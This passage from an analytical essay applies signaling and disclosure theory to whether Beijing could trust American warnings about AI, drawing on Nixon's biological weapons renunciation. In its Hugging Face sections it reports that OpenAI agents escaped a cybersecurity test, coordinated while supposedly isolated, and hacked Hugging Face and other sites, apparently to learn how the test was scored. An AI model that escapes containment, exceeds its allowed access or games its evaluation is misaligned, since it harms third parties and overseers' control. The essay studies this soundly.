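All three quantities could differ between the types, but in the simplest case only v does. Suppose the lead that mutual limits would preserve is worth 5 to both types. The alarmed sender also thinks there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that would mean a loss of 100 for it and that B's cooperation would avert. Removing that risk is worth another 15, so v is 20 for the alarmed sender and 5 for the schemer.

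| What A does | c | g | Net cost | Schemer does it? | Alarmed sender does it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts its largest training runs for a year | 10 | 1 | 9 | No | Yes |
| The same, but the halt frees chips that A badly needs for paying customers | 10 | 6 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Stops publishing its best AI research | 3 | 4 | −1 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives up AI development for good | 40 | 1 | 39 | No | No |

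In the first row, B can conclude that A is alarmed. In the third, A gains more from keeping its research away from B than it loses by not publishing, so either type would withhold it even if nobody were watching. The same goes for any act where g is at least as large as c. The likelihood ratio is 1, so B should learn nothing, even though A can truthfully say it has made a sacrifice.

In the second row, the schemer will also halt, accepting a net cost of 4 to gain the 5 that being believed is worth. A hurried analyst would miss this, because the halt still costs A more than it brings in and so looks like a real sacrifice. With these numbers, the halt stops being informative once g reaches 5, only half of what the halt costs. Much of the argument over chip export controls is about the size of g.

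B has to guess the side-gain g, and if it guesses too high it will dismiss a genuine sacrifice. An alarmed sender that wants to be believed should therefore look for acts whose side-gain is zero or negative. For example, it could give B valuable safety research. If the research helps B catch up, g is negative and the net cost is higher than c.

A sacrifice that no schemer would make is equivalent to the proof of sincerity in the earlier example, which raised B's estimate of the danger from 5% to 12% instead of 8%. Real sacrifices will distinguish schemers from sincere senders less reliably. If one schemer in five would make the sacrifice and one sincere sender in five would refuse, a warning with the sacrifice has a ratio of about 2.2 and raises B's estimate to between 10% and 11%. A warning without it has a ratio of only 1.3 and raises the estimate to a little over 6%. B should therefore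 give the warning less weight if it knows that A refused to make a suitable sacrifice.

The size of a sacrifice is also evidence of how strongly A believes in the danger. In the first row of the table, a sender that thought catastrophe only 2% likely would value being believed at 7, so it would not accept a net cost of 9. A sender that does accept it must put the chance at 4% or more, and if the net cost were 17 the minimum would be 12%. B could not learn this much from words alone. But to work out these minimums, B has to know how bad A thinks the catastrophe would be, and a fanatic will sacrifice as much as a careful observer with good evidence.

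A could get around this by staking the money on the facts. Suppose A deposits 10 with a neutral party and forfeits it if independent testers fail to find a specified dangerous capability in A's models within two years. If A is 90% sure they will find it, A expects to lose 1, but if A knows the claim is false, it expects to lose all 10. This reducible cost would depend on whether A is right rather than on how A behaves. The terms would be hard to write, though, because they would have to name something testers can find in a laboratory. If the bet were on the catastrophe itself, A would lose its deposit when its warning succeeded in preventing the catastrophe.

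### When AI changes the sender

So far the cost, the side-gain and A's character have all stayed fixed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines what happens when AI itself changes them. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states, which they call "trampling". An adversary that expected to be trampled might start a war to prevent it. Because they study how a state could show benign intent, not how it could show that AI is dangerous to everyone, their results need some adjustment before they apply to a warning.

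In their model, A is either restrained or aggressive, and B doesn't know which. A sends a signal, and B decides whether to attack. If B doesn't attack, A gains a decisive strategic advantage (roughly, a lasting ability to get its way in everything) and then chooses whether to use it against B. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war, and domination is worth 100 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one.

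In this setting, no sunk cost can show that A is restrained. A restrained A gains 20 from being believed, because it avoids the war. An aggressive A gains 120, because it also goes on to dominate B. A sacrifice would have to exceed 120 to deter the aggressive type, but the restrained type would not sacrifice more than 20. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since A bears them whether or not it goes on to dominate B.

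Tying hands can work by removing A's reason to use the advantage. If using it would bring a penalty of at least 100, even an aggressive A leaves it unused, so B no longer needs to know which type it faces, though it still can't tell. Reducible costs can do the same, for instance if A loses a deposit by attacking. For such penalties to reveal A's type as well, the appendices must also assume that an aggressive A would rather fight at once than hold the advantage and not use it.

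The penalty for breaking a promise may be too small to deter a state that AI has made much more powerful, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A sum that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer, and a state that dominates the world has little reason to fear for its reputation. American voters may not care much about a broken promise to an adversary either. One of their more speculative remedies is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that a state forfeits if it breaks its word. The United States could house a large number of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if America attacked. But it is unclear how many chips would be enough, and an America strong enough to overpower its rivals might be able to take them back.

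The type-shift problem is that a government's character can change. A restrained president may lose an election, or may become less restrained as domination comes within reach. In the model, B holds off only if the chance of such a change is no greater than B's loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled. If those losses are 20 and 200, B will tolerate a 10% chance. At 5% a year, the cumulative chance passes that limit in the third year, even if A was sincere at the start.

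B needs less reassurance if it is unsure of its fears. Suppose B sees a 50% chance of each of three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that America would get it, and that America would use it to trample B. The chance of being trampled is then 12.5%. A signal that lowers only the third probability, from 50% to 40%, brings that chance down to the 10% that B will tolerate. Patell and Guest consider this kind of uncertainty realistic, which is why they think a package of modest measures might be enough.

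The result about sunk costs does not always hold for warnings. It depends on the aggressive type gaining more from being believed than the restrained type does. A warning can reverse this, since the alarmed sender also expects to avert a catastrophe. In the earlier table, being believed was worth 20 to the alarmed sender and 5 to the schemer, so there were sacrifices that only the alarmed sender would make. The power-shift problem could undo this. If B responded to the warning by halting while A secretly carried on towards domination, being believed might be worth 100 to the schemer, who would then be willing to make any sacrifice that the alarmed sender would.

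B has some control over how informative A's sacrifice is, because v, the schemer's gain from persuading B, depends on what B does once persuaded. If B at first offers joint tests of AI models rather than a halt, a schemer gains little, so even a moderate sacrifice by A remains informative. If B announces that it will stop all AI development as soon as A proves its sincerity, a schemer has a much stronger incentive to fake that proof.

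A change in the sender's type matters less for a warning than for a promise. A new president in Washington doesn't alter how dangerous AI is, so B can keep what it learned about the danger from the last administration's sacrifice. But B can't assume that the new administration will respect the limits.

### The American renunciation of biological weapons

Richard Nixon's announcement of 25 November 1969 may be the closest historical parallel to an AI warning backed by a sacrifice. Nixon said that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He therefore committed the United States to destroying its entire stock of biological agents and confining its research to defences such as vaccines, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

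The United States gave up a working biological arsenal. In *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, Tucker and Mahan (2009) describe a complex that included a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air test site at Dugway Proving Ground. They write that both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s.

Still, the net cost was probably low. America kept its nuclear weapons, which could deter a germ attack as well as any other. The chemical and biological programmes had become a major public controversy, so ending one of them brought Nixon some relief at home. America already had an expensive means of mass killing, so it also stood to benefit from a general taboo that discouraged poorer countries from acquiring a cheap one. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, finds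 it remarkable that neither Nixon nor his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, mentions the decision in his memoirs. The omission is weak evidence that neither man remembered it as a painful sacrifice. A Soviet analyst who worked out c − g might reasonably have concluded that an America with no fear of epidemics would have made the same decision.

The Soviet government did roughly the opposite of what Nixon must have hoped. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the Soviet decision to build a huge new programme, based on genetic engineering, to between 1969 and 1972. The existing programme was doing so badly in the late 1960s that, according to one of its scientists, the military considered ending it. The new programme broke the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, as President Boris Yeltsin admitted after the Soviet Union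 dissolved.

There is little direct evidence of whether Soviet leaders believed Nixon, because the Soviet documents remain classified. A secret decree of August 1967 reviewed what Soviet leaders saw as an extensive American programme and called for matching preparations. It came two years before Nixon's announcement, however, and the historian Raymond Garthoff could find only a reference to it in an archive index. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed the announcement. But Alibek joined the programme in the mid-1970s, and Zilinskas points out that even managers in its civilian branch lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made such decisions.

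The best-documented influence on the decision is Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo and wanted money for Soviet biology, which he feared was falling hopelessly behind. Former colleagues say he remarked that officials would not fund anyone who offered ten medicines but would fully support anyone who offered a weapon. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov probably argued that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to create new germs for weapons. If so, the argument presumably persuaded people who doubted that America had really stopped. But the account of his memorandum comes from a defector who had only heard about it from friends.

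American intelligence made the doubts worse by contradicting its own government's costly signal. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff 2000) describes how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general secretly working for the Americans, passed Moscow false reports that the United States was continuing its biological weapons programme in secret. Moscow stepped up its own work in January 1973, at about the time it was receiving these reports. They may have come too late to cause the original decision, which could have been made as early as 1969. But they can only have undermined whatever credibility Nixon's announcement had.

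Soviet expansion is also poor evidence of disbelief, because Moscow had a motive to expand even if it believed Nixon. If America really had disarmed, a secret Soviet programme would have no competitor. And if Ovchinnikov's lobbying was decisive, Moscow might have expanded whatever it thought of Nixon. Expansion was fairly likely whether Moscow disbelieved Nixon, believed him, or acted because of the lobbying, so it does little to distinguish between these cases.

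The Soviet Union even had its own evidence that these weapons were hard to control. In the early 1970s, Zilinskas reports, smallpox virus escaped from an open-air weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea and several people died, but the programme kept growing. Even if Soviet leaders had believed Nixon's warning about epidemics, they might not have stopped.

The case doesn't refute the idea that sacrifices should count, because the sacrifice was modest, the sender undercut it, and nobody outside the Russian archives knows how its intended audience took it. But it exposes a gap in the condition derived above, which assumes that B can observe A's sacrifice. Moscow had no reliable way to rule out a secret American programme, and a bluffer that can work in secret sacrifices less. Take the year-long halt that cost A 10, with a side-gain of 1. If a schemer could carry on 60% of the work in secret,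 the halt would cost it only 4, or 3 after the side-gain, a loss it would accept in order to be believed. With these numbers, the halt separates the two types only if B can be confident that A is hiding less than 40% of the work.

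## The view that only checkable evidence should count

Moscow could not see inside American laboratories, so it could not tell whether Nixon's sacrifice was real. A receiver in that position might ignore what a rival says and what it claims to give up, and count only evidence it can check for itself. Game theorists call sharing such evidence verifiable disclosure, where the rival can withhold evidence but can't fake it. A test result that the receiver can reproduce on its own computers would qualify. A receiver that insists on this standard can also learn something when the rival shows it nothing.

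### Why silence counts against the sender

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the central result in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. It applies to sellers who know their product's quality and can keep quiet about it but can't lie.

The cheap-talk example shows how this works. Again, let x be the limits, from 0 to 1, that B would want if it knew all the facts. Suppose A has a file that proves what x is, and A wants limits as strict as possible. With no information, B would choose 0.5. If B also chose 0.5 whenever A stayed silent, A would open the file only when x was above 0.5. B would realize this, take silence to mean that x lay between 0 and 0.5, and choose 0.25. But then A would gain by opening a file that showed 0.4, so B would have to lower its response to silence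 again, to 0.2 or less. This process, which economists call unraveling, stops only when A opens the file for every x above 0 and B treats silence as 0.

In the cheap-talk model, a sender this biased could not communicate anything. Here, A's bias leads it to open the file, so B learns x exactly. B doesn't need to estimate q, the chance that A would warn regardless of the facts. A strict skeptic could therefore argue that American companies have no proof of a coming catastrophe, because they would have shown it if they did.

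The inference reverses when the sender wants AI to look safe. If Washington tested a model and refused to release the results, B should suspect they were alarming.

### Whether A has anything to show

Unraveling depends on B knowing that A has a file. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), a paper about company managers who may or may not have news for investors. Suppose A has the file with probability p and otherwise knows no more than B does. An A with no file has to stay silent, and an A with a weak file can pretend to be in the same position. B's best response to silence, s, is an average over both cases:

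s = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If p is 0.75, B responds to silence with limits of 0.33. An A whose file shows 0.2 will withhold it and get stricter limits than the facts justify. If p is 0.99, s falls to 0.09, so B can interpret silence almost as harshly as Grossman and Milgrom would.

Nobody has evidence that settles whether frontier AI will cause a catastrophe. On that question p is close to 0, because a sincerely frightened A would have no more proof than a scheming one. The strict skeptic is therefore wrong to treat the lack of proof as good evidence of safety.

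A does know the answer to some narrower questions, though. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz inferred that OpenAI had gone on training the same model. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, urged the company to say publicly how it had handled this. OpenAI can't plausibly lack the information, so a long silence would have justified suspicion, although a company's lawyers might also advise silence when there is nothing to hide. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor, so he had some interest in asking.)

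### Choosing which tests to run

A can also influence B through its choice of tests, even if it publishes every result honestly and B knows exactly how each test works. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011).

Suppose B puts the danger at 5% and will accept limits once its estimate reaches 50%. With a perfect test, B would accept limits 5% of the time. A instead designs a test that raises an alarm in every dangerous world and in 1 of every 19 safe ones. Out of 100 worlds, the alarm goes off in all 5 dangerous ones and in 5 of the 95 safe ones. An alarm therefore raises B's estimate to 50%, and B accepts limits 10% of the time, twice as often as the danger is real.

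B has reasoned correctly throughout, yet it gains nothing from the test. After an alarm, it is indifferent between accepting limits and refusing them, and after a clean result it refuses them, as it would have without the test. B's skepticism does offer some protection. A can get its way at most 10% of the time, which is B's prior (5%) divided by the estimate at which B acts (50%). If B's prior were 30%, A could obtain limits 60% of the time.

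B does worse if it doesn't know how many tests A ran. With the hit rate and false-alarm rate used earlier, an alarm from a single test has a likelihood ratio of 9. But if A runs 20 independent tests of this kind and shows B only an alarming one, the ratio falls to about 1.1, because the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe world is 88%. A 5% estimate of danger should then stay below 6%. B could check the published result carefully and find nothing wrong with it. B needs the full list of tests, preferably before A runs them, or the right to choose some of them itself.

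Tests can also make AI look safer than it is. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model a set of tests whose result is the highest level of danger that any test detects. A system can be more dangerous than its results suggest but never less, so the result is a lower bound. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they miss a system that has passed a danger threshold is

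e^(−rd)

where r is the sensitivity and d is how far past the threshold the system has gone. With r at 1, the tests miss 37% of systems that are one unit past the threshold and 14% of those that are two units past it. If B's prior is 5% that a system is one unit past, a clean result lowers it only to about 2%. Where the tests have a gap, r is zero and a clean result means nothing. Bova and colleagues also find that competition between laboratories can prevent good tests from being built up, or prevent anyone from acting on them.

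A warning is easier to check than a reassurance, in that B can verify that a model is able to do something dangerous by seeing it happen once. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI assurance, argues that tests of behaviour can't verify the safety claims that governments now ask for. Tools for reading a model's internal workings might do better, but according to the paper, the largest laboratories other than Anthropic have moved away from the most ambitious such work.

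Even so, demonstrating a capability is far from proving the danger hypothesis. Engineers can estimate the risk of a nuclear accident because they can list most of the ways a reactor can fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that engineers can't make such a list for general-purpose AI. B could confirm every test result A has and still disagree with A about the chance of catastrophe.

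### Two laboratories with private warnings

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* combines selective disclosure with the pressure to race. In the model, two laboratories each hold private evidence of risk and can pay for a safety project.

The paper calls its first result a hysteresis trap. In physics, hysteresis means that a system can stay in its old state after conditions change. Each laboratory acts only when its estimate of the risk passes some threshold, and it sets that threshold too high because it fears losing its position. Even a compelling warning then fails to trigger joint action.

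Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the project costs a laboratory 4, and the laboratory loses another 16 in ground to its rival if the rival doesn't do the same. The project removes a 10% risk of a catastrophe in which the laboratory would lose 100. Acting alone, the laboratory gains 10 and loses 20, so it keeps racing. If both acted, each would gain at least 10 and spend 4. Neither will act alone until the risk reaches 20%, so a warning that raises the estimate from 5% to 15% won't persuade either to do so.

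*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about "warning shots", meaning serious but limited AI disasters. In its model, even a real disaster is unlikely to slow the race unless it leads to new rules, such as liability, that change what the players stand to gain.

The early-warning paper's second result is that selective disclosure by a laboratory can reduce trust. The paper concludes that for a warning to be as credible as possible, the rival "must be close to verifying evidence for themselves". It also examines whether laboratories could game current early warning systems and offers a simplified way to score warnings. The scoring starts from a published safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. This one addresses the risk of an AI scheming against its developers.

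The earlier discount formula suggests why near-complete checking matters so much. With q still at 0.5, an unchecked warning has a ratio of 1.73. If B can run a check that never rejects a true warning and exposes a share d of the false ones, a warning that survives it has a ratio of 1.73/(1 − d).

| Share of false warnings the check exposes (d) | Likelihood ratio | A 5% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|
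| 0 | 1.7 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 15% |
| 0.75 | 6.9 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 17 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 173 | 90% |

A check that exposes half of all false warnings adds only seven points to B's estimate, while improving the check from 90% to 99% adds 42 points. The table also leaves out deterrence. A schemer that expects B to catch it may not send a false warning.

If being "close to verifying" depends partly on technical skill, B must not be too far behind A. At the present gap, Chinese developers may soon be able to look for the same dangers in their own models, but they would have to wait if the American lead grew, as Anthropic wants. So the chip controls that some American companies recommend alongside their warnings would also make those warnings harder for Beijing to check.

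B will also want to check what A does, but better information can at first make things worse. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia that Clark describes, models two firms that raise the risk of disaster as they scale up their technology. Each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped. At middling levels of trust, faster detection at first makes waiting for confirmation more attractive, so neither firm stops early. Stopping becomes the safe choice only when detection is faster still. If trust is low, both firms keep racing until disaster occurs.

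### Proof that reveals too much

A may have good evidence but withhold it because revealing it would harm A. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson studied governments that had intelligence about other countries' secret nuclear programmes. These governments often wanted to reveal it, but that could expose the spies or satellites that collected it. A state that accuses another without showing its evidence is asking others to trust its word.

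Carnegie and Carson find that an international organization can help if it can act on secret intelligence without disclosing it. When the International Atomic Energy Agency got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more with it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. But the governments that supply the intelligence gain quiet influence over the agency. B would have to trust such an agency instead of A, and a suspicious B might ask which governments had supplied its intelligence.

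Proof of an AI danger can also be dangerous in itself. Convincing evidence that a model can break into a power grid would include a method for doing so. Washington would be very unlikely to share that with Beijing, and Beijing shouldn't infer from the refusal that the evidence doesn't exist. This is much like Dye's case, except that A now stays silent because speaking would be dangerous.

The dilemma is milder for some dangers than for others. Evidence that AI can help people build weapons is risky to share because it teaches B, or whoever steals it from B, how to build them. Evidence that AI agents escape their developers' control is usually less useful to an attacker. This helps A, because the two countries' interests overlap most on loss of control.

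### Ways to check without full disclosure

Tiered access is the usual proposal. Jackson and colleagues, whose report draws on a workshop with 22 experts, want "transparent and tiered disclosure". In one version, the public would see a summary of a dangerous finding, approved testers would see the methods, and a handful of people would see the details. But a rival government would probably be in the lowest tier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further. In Axios' *First look* (2026), he says companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders could then check a company's claims without being able to run a copy of its model.

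B could also test A's model without possessing it. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests on the other's public models, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). So rivals can examine each other's products without giving up their secrets. But A's warning is likely to rest on unreleased models, which A would be most reluctant to let B test. A could also learn what B is worried about by studying B's test questions.

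B could avoid most of these problems by replicating A's results on its own models. A would give B the design of an experiment, such as a set of tasks in which A's agents had ignored their instructions. B would run the experiment on Chinese models and computers, with nobody from A present. B wouldn't need to trust A's honesty, but it would still have to judge whether the experiment was fair.

B would also be a good replicator because it wants to prove A wrong. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that independent replications are uncommon in AI, that researchers have little incentive to disprove published results, and that hostile attempts at replication should become the default.

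A failed replication would be hard to interpret, since B's models might just be too weak to show the same misbehaviour. Suppose B's weaker models have a 50% chance of showing it if the danger is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. A successful replication then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises B's estimate that the danger is real from 5% to 34%, while a failure lowers it only to 2.7%. B should therefore repeat the experiment as its models improve.

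When A can't show its evidence yet, it can still arrange to prove later that it had the evidence. It can use a hash function, a public procedure that turns any document into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string or find a second document that gives the same string. Suppose A discovers serious flaws in widely used software. It writes a report, adds random text so that nobody can guess the contents, and publishes only the string. Once engineers have repaired the flaws, A releases the report. B runs it through the same function, and if the strings match, B knows that A had the report when it published the string and hasn't altered it since.

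That doesn't show that the report is correct, though in this example the software's makers could confirm the flaws. A could also publish strings for twenty contradictory reports and later release only the one that turned out to be correct. To prevent this, A would have to number the strings and promise to release every report behind them by a fixed date. B learns very little until the reports are released, so the method is better for building a reputation than for giving an urgent warning.

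B cannot tell from any of this whether A is secretly continuing work it promised to stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends research into mechanisms built into AI hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a commitment without exposing proprietary information. If such mechanisms worked, B could put an upper limit on how far A was evading a promised halt, which Moscow could not do in 1969.

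### What a foreign government could check about the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of the strict skeptic's standard because several parties hold evidence about it. It began when OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a cybersecurity test, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, also published reports in late August.

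Beijing can be confident that the attack happened. The victim announced it before anyone had named OpenAI, so this was not a warning that an AI company had chosen to release. OpenAI also had little to gain from admitting that it had lost control of its own product. The concern that a company might run twenty tests and publish only the alarming one therefore hardly applies, at least for this incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* adds that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. A government that found traces of such agents in its own records could confirm the hacking without relying on American claims.

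The cause is much harder to check from abroad. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Those conclusions rest on records that OpenAI controls and Beijing cannot inspect.

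How much the attack should change Beijing's view of the danger hypothesis depends a good deal on what caused it. A skeptic could call it an industrial accident in which a company set its agents to practise hacking and failed to contain them. Clark finds much the same facts more worrying. In his account, the agents never decided to betray anyone. They did whatever helped them complete their task, and people then had to fight them because there was no simple off switch. If he is right, other agents could go wrong in the same way without any unusual motive. Chinese laboratories could get better evidence on this than another American report would give Beijing by setting large groups of their own agents difficult tasks in a sealed environment and watching whether they cooperate to evade their limits.

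China may have had a small part in ending the incident. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that Hugging Face's attackers were "ultimately contained with assistance from an open-source Chinese model developed by Z.ai". Xiao Qian is the Tsinghua scholar who accused Amodei of wanting restrictions on cheap Chinese competitors. The story helps her case for open models and cooperation, but it may well be true. Even Z.ai might not be able to confirm it, because anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer seeing what it is used for. Hugging Face's records would be the best evidence.

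If the story is true, it suggests that defenders could contain these agents with tools already freely available, which is slight evidence against the more extreme versions of the danger hypothesis. It doesn't mean that Beijing has inside knowledge of the attack, since using a Chinese model sends nothing back to China.

### The US–China incident channel

If a similar attack crossed the Pacific, the two governments would now have an agreed way to discuss it. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold talks on AI. Xiao says these would be the first official ones in two years. At their September summit in Washington, the two leaders agreed on a regular dialogue and on what the Chinese foreign ministry called "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's version was similar but used Trump's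 term "SI" instead of "AI".

War on the Rocks (2026) points out that the channel has no means of verification or enforcement, and compares it to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps to reduce the risk of an accidental conflict. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. They added centres for exchanging nuclear information in 1987, and in 2013 the centres also began to handle cyber crises. Such arrangements are easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces required by the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

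A message sent through the channel is still cheap talk unless it contains something the other side can check. If Washington used the channel to say that frontier AI was becoming dangerous, Beijing should give the message no more weight than the same words in a speech. But suppose Washington reported that an American company's AI agents had escaped, when they had done so, and which Chinese systems they had probably entered. Chinese engineers could check those systems within hours. If they found the intrusion there, Beijing would have verified the report without inspecting anything in America.

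Beijing would still need to know whether the intrusion was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident, so that claim alone would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and wouldn't help Beijing decide. Washington would also have to give something an attacker would want to withhold, such as the information Beijing needed to shut the agents out.

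Regular use would also make silence more informative. If both sides promised to report every incident of a defined kind, and Beijing then discovered one that Washington had known about and not reported, Washington would find it hard to claim that it had nothing to report. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line.

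It also matters whether the people sending and receiving a warning understand the evidence. A commentary from Fudan University, written after the May summit, cites a Reuters report that the two countries' trade negotiators were mainly coordinating the AI talks. Trade teams meet often, which makes them a stable channel, but they also bargain over chips, so a technical warning sent through them may look like a bargaining move. Xiao would prefer to begin with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, a joint technical working group, and expert meetings in third countries.

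The Shenzhen summit in November produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, and both sides promised more cooperation. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent had been preparing could be more useful than the hotline. If American and Chinese testers used some of the same methods, each country could check the other's alarming results by running the same test on its own models.

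## The view that outside corroboration should count

Beijing can't rerun most of the tests behind an American warning, since the most worrying models are usually unreleased. It can still check whether anyone outside the American companies has studied the danger and reached the same conclusion. Agreement helps B only if the third party could have disagreed. An ally that would almost certainly back A whatever the facts adds almost no evidence, as does a sender with a q of 0.9.

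B therefore has to know what a third party wants before it counts that party's agreement as evidence. Even someone with no stake in the dispute can be a poor witness.

### Why B may disbelieve a neutral mediator

In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight to get them back. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Britain fought and won. In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, and the Russians told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms.

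Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, explains the difference by the messengers' sympathies. Haig admitted that he favoured the British, so he would have said that Britain would fight even if he had thought it was bluffing. Russia leaned towards Serbia and had no such motive. (Kydd notes a rival account in which Moscow had already stopped backing Milosevic and the invasion threat mattered little.)

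More surprisingly, Kydd finds that a mediator with no preference between the two sides also lacks credibility if she only wants to prevent a war. She can make peace more likely by telling each side that the other will fight, so she has a reason to say so even when it is false.

The same problem arises with a warning about AI. Suppose limits on B would remove the risk of catastrophe, and B will accept them if a mediator reports that AI is dangerous. The mediator has seen evidence that puts the risk at either 15% or 2%, and she would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If she would lose nothing from the limits, she reports danger in both cases, because removing even a 2% risk is worth 2 to her, so B learns nothing from her report. If she would lose 5 from the limits, she honestly reports danger at 15% and safety at 2%, because removing the risk is worth 15 to her in the first case and only 2 in the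 second. If she would lose 30, she reports safety in both cases. With these numbers, only a mediator who would lose between 2 and 15 from the limits reports honestly in both cases. Kydd's model also has a lower and an upper bound of this kind.

Calvert's decision-maker listens to a like-minded adviser because that adviser's dissent is so informative. Kydd's listener needs a like-minded mediator for the more basic reason that nobody else has an incentive to be honest.

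Organizations whose purpose is to reduce the risk from AI lose little if China slows down, so Beijing could accept that they are sincere and still expect them to err toward high estimates of the risk. A Chinese developer, or a country that relies on cheap Chinese models, would be a better messenger because it would share some of China's losses from limits on AI.

Such messengers are scarce. Kydd points out that an effective mediator has to lean towards one side while knowing a lot about the other, and few do both. Haig understood the British well partly because of the ties that made Argentina distrust him. Similarly, nearly everyone who has examined unreleased American models works for an American company, the American government or an allied one.

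### Approval from people who disagree

An institution can include members with different leanings. Alexander Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), argues that powerful states seek UN Security Council approval before using force, even when they could act without it, because outsiders learn more from that approval than from the support of like-minded states, which would have agreed anyway. The Council has fifteen members from different regions and with different interests. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members.

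Thompson thinks that foreign governments and foreign publics learn different things when a state takes its policy to the Council. The state accepts delay, bargaining, scrutiny and a narrower choice of policies. A more aggressive state would be less willing to accept these burdens, so other governments learn something about the intentions of a state that does. Foreign publics learn from the Council's approval that the policy probably serves more than one country's interests. Accepting the burdens is thus evidence of sincerity, while the approval is closer to evidence of accuracy. In a January 2003 poll, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

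Thompson calls the Council neutral, which seems to contradict Kydd, but the two use the word differently. Kydd's neutral mediator doesn't care about the terms of a deal. Thompson's neutral institution has members who care a great deal and disagree with each other. If the Council endorsed an American warning about AI, Russia would have had to let the resolution through, and Russia has little wish to help Washington. (China would have had to let it through as well, so the resolution would hardly come as news to Beijing.)

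There is some evidence that people weigh approval in this way. Chapman (2009), in *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy*, studied American military disputes between 1946 and 2001. When the UN Security Council supported the president, his approval rating rose more if the permanent members' preferences were further from America's.

The theoretical support is weaker. In Chapman's 2007 model, an institution's support is more convincing if its pivotal member is attached to the status quo. *Information and International Institutions Revisited* (Fey, Jo and Kenkel, 2012) found that the audience in this model didn't update its beliefs correctly. The corrected model has some equilibria in which the institution informs its audience and others in which the audience ignores what it says. A diverse institution can therefore inform its audience but isn't guaranteed to, a result that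 resembles Crawford and Sobel's.

Erik Voeten raised a different doubt in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (2005). He argues that governments value the Council's approval because they have come to treat it as marking the line a superpower shouldn't cross. On that view, approval shows that other governments will tolerate a policy. B might therefore learn from a UN resolution favouring limits on AI that most countries found limits acceptable, but learn little about the danger.

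### When opposed biases reveal the truth

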